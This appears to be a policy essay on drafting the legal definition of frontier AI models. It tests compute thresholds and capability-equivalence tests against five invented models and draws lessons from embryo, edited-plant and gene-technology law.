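The list of subjects might include finding security flaws and designing pathogens. The reference model is an existing model, and its developer must keep a working copy for comparison. Similarly, Policy@Manchester (2024) argued that a regulator cannot assess embryo models without a definition of an embryo to compare them with.

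The clause is meant to cover models above a fixed level of ability, so its default lowers the threshold. Halving the threshold each year matches the slow end of estimates of algorithmic progress. The halving also gives the regulator a reason to meet the deadline, since a lower threshold means more models to supervise.

### Five invented models

Suppose the clause is in force and developers have trained these models:

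- The leading model took 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer spends $20 billion a year on research.
- The efficient model is equally able but took only 4 × 10^24. It comes from a start-up that spends $60 million a year.
- The distilled model took 8 × 10^23. The leading model's developer trained it on that model's answers. It matches the reference model at finding security flaws but is much weaker at most other things.
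- The inference-heavy model took 2 × 10^24, and its developer spends $200 million a year. It is modest at ordinary settings but matches the reference model when it uses 1,000 times more computation per task.
- The overtaken model took 3 × 10^25, and its developer spends $3 billion a year. It falls short of the reference model in every subject, and extra inference hardly helps it.

A law with this purpose should cover every model here except the overtaken one. In the table, the capability test compares average scores on general benchmarks at ordinary settings, much as California's abandoned 2024 draft did. The developer test covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

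| Model | 10^25 line | 10^26 line | Capability test | Developer test | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it by presumption |
| Efficient | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it | Misses it | Covers it by equivalence |
| Distilled | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it by equivalence in one subject |
| Inference-heavy | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Covers it if each task costs $1,000 or less |
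| Overtaken | Covers it needlessly | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Covers it needlessly | Covers it until the developer rebuts the presumption |

The 10^25 threshold misclassifies four of the five models. Raising it to 10^26 corrects one error, because the overtaken model falls below the threshold, but still misses the three models that the lower threshold missed. The capability test misses the distilled model because a low average score hides its one strong subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that some systems might be dangerous in certain areas despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

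The clause looks better in the table than it would in practice, because the descriptions include what each model can do, which a regulator would have to find out.

### The errors that remain

Suppose developers train 300 general-purpose models a year with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and 15 of them match the reference model in at least one listed subject. If the tests detect 90% of those 15 and wrongly flag 5% of the other 285, they will detect 13 or 14 matching models, miss one or two, and wrongly flag about 14 others. Roughly half the flagged developers will therefore take on duties they should not have. The regulator can release the wrongly flagged models under paragraph 4, but only after a second round of testing.

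The tests also cost money. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a training run of 10^22 operations takes 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. A run of 10^23 would therefore take about 160 chips for a week, which some universities could manage. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, but paragraph 3 adds back some of that burden. A drafter could raise the 10^23 figure to spare small developers, but above 8 × 10^23 the distilled model might no longer be covered, depending on how much computation was used to produce its training data.

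That count depends on how the developer distilled the model. Suppose the leading model uses a trillion parameters for each token, and so performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If it generated 200 billion tokens of answers, that took 4 × 10^23 operations and brought the distilled model's total to 1.2 × 10^24. If the developer instead ran the leading model over all 7 trillion tokens of the distilled model's training data, that alone would take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and the presumption would apply. The two distilled models might be equally capable, so even a rule that counts the leading model's operations still defines a model by the method used to make it.

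The regulator would also have to trust the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the compute rules it examined rely on self-reported numbers and that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them.

The inference-heavy model falls under the clause only because of the testing budget. If an ordinary answer costs 30 cents, using 1,000 times as much computation costs $300, which is within the limit. With a limit of $100, testers would miss the model. The budget answers Toby Ord's objection that a threshold should not depend on how somebody uses a model, because the same test applies whatever customers do. The alternative is to monitor for heavy use after release. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against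 a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

If the overtaken model could make good use of long inference, the same budget might let it match the reference model, and its developer could no longer rebut the presumption. That result would suit a law aimed at dangerous models but not one aimed at frontier models, so the drafter has to decide the law's purpose before choosing the budget.

The efficient model's developer used a fiftieth of the leading model's computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a saving that large would take about three and a half years. If a start-up achieved it suddenly, nobody could be sure that the clause applied until the tests were finished, and someone might steal the model before then. Models below 10^23 and narrow programs such as MegaSyn, which designs molecules, fall under the clause only if the regulator learns of them and designates them.

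### What the biological responses cost

Each part of the clause resembles something courts, regulators or scientists tried in biology. The matches are loose, but they give some idea of how long each part might take and who would pay for it.

| Part of the clause | Closest biological response | Time taken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Separate regime: Japan's guidelines on embryo models | Three years to write | Review and notification even for simple models |
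| Inclusive counting | Broad definition: British and Australian embryo law | Five years from the Lords' ruling to the British Act; four months for Australia's first decision | Scientists who did not set out to make an embryo |
| Equivalence test | The EU's test for edited plants | Ten years from the court ruling to application | Proof for each plant, and disputes over the limits |
| Designation | Purposive reading: the British cloning case | 16 months from the first judgment to the last | Legal uncertainty, with effects on past conduct |
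| Review date | Voluntary code: the ISSCR's guidelines for stem cell research | About a year to revise | Weak enforcement |

Like Japan's separate regime, the presumption places a whole class of things under supervision before anyone has decided what each member can do. Japan's regime took a long time to write but takes little work to apply to each case. For AI law, most of the work of writing the presumption is already done, since developers have been estimating their compute for the EU since 2025.

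Broad wording also takes time to enact but saves time later. For counting compute, a short general rule with examples in guidance seems better than a list of techniques in paragraph 2. Progress Educational Trust's *The empirical embryo* argues against that kind of detail in embryo law and proposes shortening the British definition instead.

The equivalence test is most likely to delay a bill. EU legislators had to agree on the number 20 and on which traits to exclude, and breeders still have to wait until 2028. Benchmarks go out of date faster than that, so the clause leaves the tests to the regulator. This gives the regulator a lot of power over small developers.

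Designation lets a regulator bring something under the law that belongs there but that the main definition missed, as the Lords did for cloned embryos, without waiting for a lawsuit. But Australia's experience shows that the steps after the decision can be slow. The laboratory with the iBlastoids stopped work for about 27 months before it received a licence. At 4.5-fold yearly growth, the largest AI training runs would grow about 30-fold in that time. A designation power therefore needs a deadline for the regulator as well as one for the developer, and the sample clause has no deadline for the regulator.

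The ISSCR could revise its guidelines quickly because it did not need a vote in any parliament. The HFEA needs Parliament to change the British Act. It recommended changes in 2023, but the government had still not formally responded when PoliticsHome wrote about them. A review date achieves little if the reviewer can only make recommendations, so paragraph 5 lets the regulator change the figures itself.

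These timings suggest enacting the clause in stages. A legislature could first pass the presumption, the counting rule and the designation power together. Meanwhile, companies could try out the equivalence tests under a voluntary code, and the regulator could make the tests compulsory once it knew their error rates. Until then, the regulator would have to designate models like the efficient one individually.

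### How far the comparison holds

Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, makes the closest published comparison, between Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 and the EU AI Act. The Australian Act uses what its reviewers call a process trigger. It covers work with organisms altered by "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material", subject to exclusions in regulations, and forbids that work unless it fits a permitted stream. Yusoff argues that a broad process trigger would also protect people better from AI, because it applies during research, before there is a finished product.

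Legal definitions based on method may not be bound to fail. The 1990 embryo definition failed because it named only one method. A definition that names every method in a field leaves much smaller gaps, but it covers too much. The AI equivalent would be to regulate all model training, with a list of exemptions.

Yusoff says the AI Act uses a product trigger, since it applies when a company brings a system to market. That description fits the Act's rules on high-risk systems better than the 10^25 presumption, which depends on how much compute a developer used to train the model and can require the developer to give notice before training ends. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also rejects the product view and wants policy to target the companies that build models and whoever controls data and compute.

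The Australian scheme's caseload makes it hard to copy. Since 2001 its regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licensing streams, or about 40 a year. Committees inside universities and companies also did much of the work on nearly 15,000 notifiable low-risk dealings. Yusoff suggests similar internal bodies for AI in healthcare, but acknowledges that the approach would probably curb innovation and uptake. An internal committee at an AI company would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its employer's most valuable product.

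Verity Harding, who worked in technology and politics, also draws on embryo research. In her book *AI Needs You*, she uses the history of IVF to argue for wider public involvement in AI. "AI is too important just to be left to the AI community alone," she told TIME. Aylett, in a Morning Star review titled *How history suggests AI might be regulated*, found the book useful but politically blind. Exeter Cathedral's *Book Review* questioned Harding's parallel with the treaty on outer space, because companies rather than states are driving AI. That objection also applies to the parallel with embryology, since a British scientist needs a licence before starting an embryo experiment, while AI companies generally begin training without asking anyone's permission.

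Voluntary restraint transfers to AI less well than broad wording does. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how biologists in the 1970s paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. His work violated his country's regulations, and other researchers who knew of it had not stopped him. Vermeer thinks genetic engineering may be a useful model for AI that is easy to obtain but dangerous, though he considers none of his historical examples a perfect match. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and argues that self-policing by experts is never enough. Because AI has thousands of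 developers and offers large profits, a voluntary code looks more useful for trying out tests than for enforcing limits.

The 14-day rule also reflects a view about the moral status of embryos. To someone who holds it, growing an embryo to day 16 is wrong even if no harm follows. Training a model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is not wrong in itself, and the amount of compute matters only as evidence of risk. In *Embryo research*, Symons quotes Warnock's argument that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. That argument therefore does not apply to compute.

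The difference in purpose also changes the argument for treating equivalent things alike. Two indistinguishable embryos arguably have the same moral claim to protection, whereas equivalent AI models warrant equal treatment because they expose the public to the same danger. A legislature can weigh that danger against cost, so it might reasonably give a start-up lighter paperwork than a large company while requiring both to guard equally dangerous models.

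A late decision can do more damage in AI than in embryo research, because a laboratory can end an experiment when a regulator rules against it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Paragraph 4 therefore imposes security duties while the regulator is still deciding, and it should probably also ban open release during those weeks.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and finds that many of the lessons do not rely on close similarity, which is a reason to compare fields as different as biology and AI. Even learning why a policy would not transfer can be useful. The biological cases are most useful for checking how the parts of a definition fit together. When the Court of Appeal brought cloned embryos into the British Act, the 14-day limit had no starting point for them.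 The sample clause could create the same fault. If the statute told developers to notify the regulator within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, the efficient model would be covered but would never reach that count, so its notification period would never begin. For a model that qualifies by equivalence, the period should run from the test result.

### Questions for a draft definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for legal definitions, mostly from EU and American legal principles. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett's requirement of flexibility includes using only elements that are unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. A compute threshold cannot meet that condition, so a drafter who uses one has to provide for revision. These questions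 apply Schuett's requirements to the faults in the embryo, plant and AI laws:

1. Is the definition meant to cover the most advanced things of the day, or everything above a fixed level of danger?
2. Which words describe a method or an input? If somebody made the same thing another way, would the definition still cover it?
3. If the definition covers that other way, do the time limits, consent rules, exemptions and penalties still work?
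4. Can people tell before they start whether the law will apply to them, using information they already have?
5. Who can check the measurement without relying on the person who reported it?
6. Could somebody lower the measured figure without changing the finished thing?
7. If the law uses an equivalence test, what is the reference, how close is close enough, and who pays for the comparison?
8. How often will the test miss something or flag it wrongly, and who has to prove the mistake?
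9. What happens when the same result takes a tenth of the money or computation?
10. Who can bring in a case that the wording missed, how quickly must they decide, and which duties apply in the meantime?
11. Who can change the numbers, by what date, and what happens if they do nothing?
12. When the line moves, which duties continue for things that people have already made?
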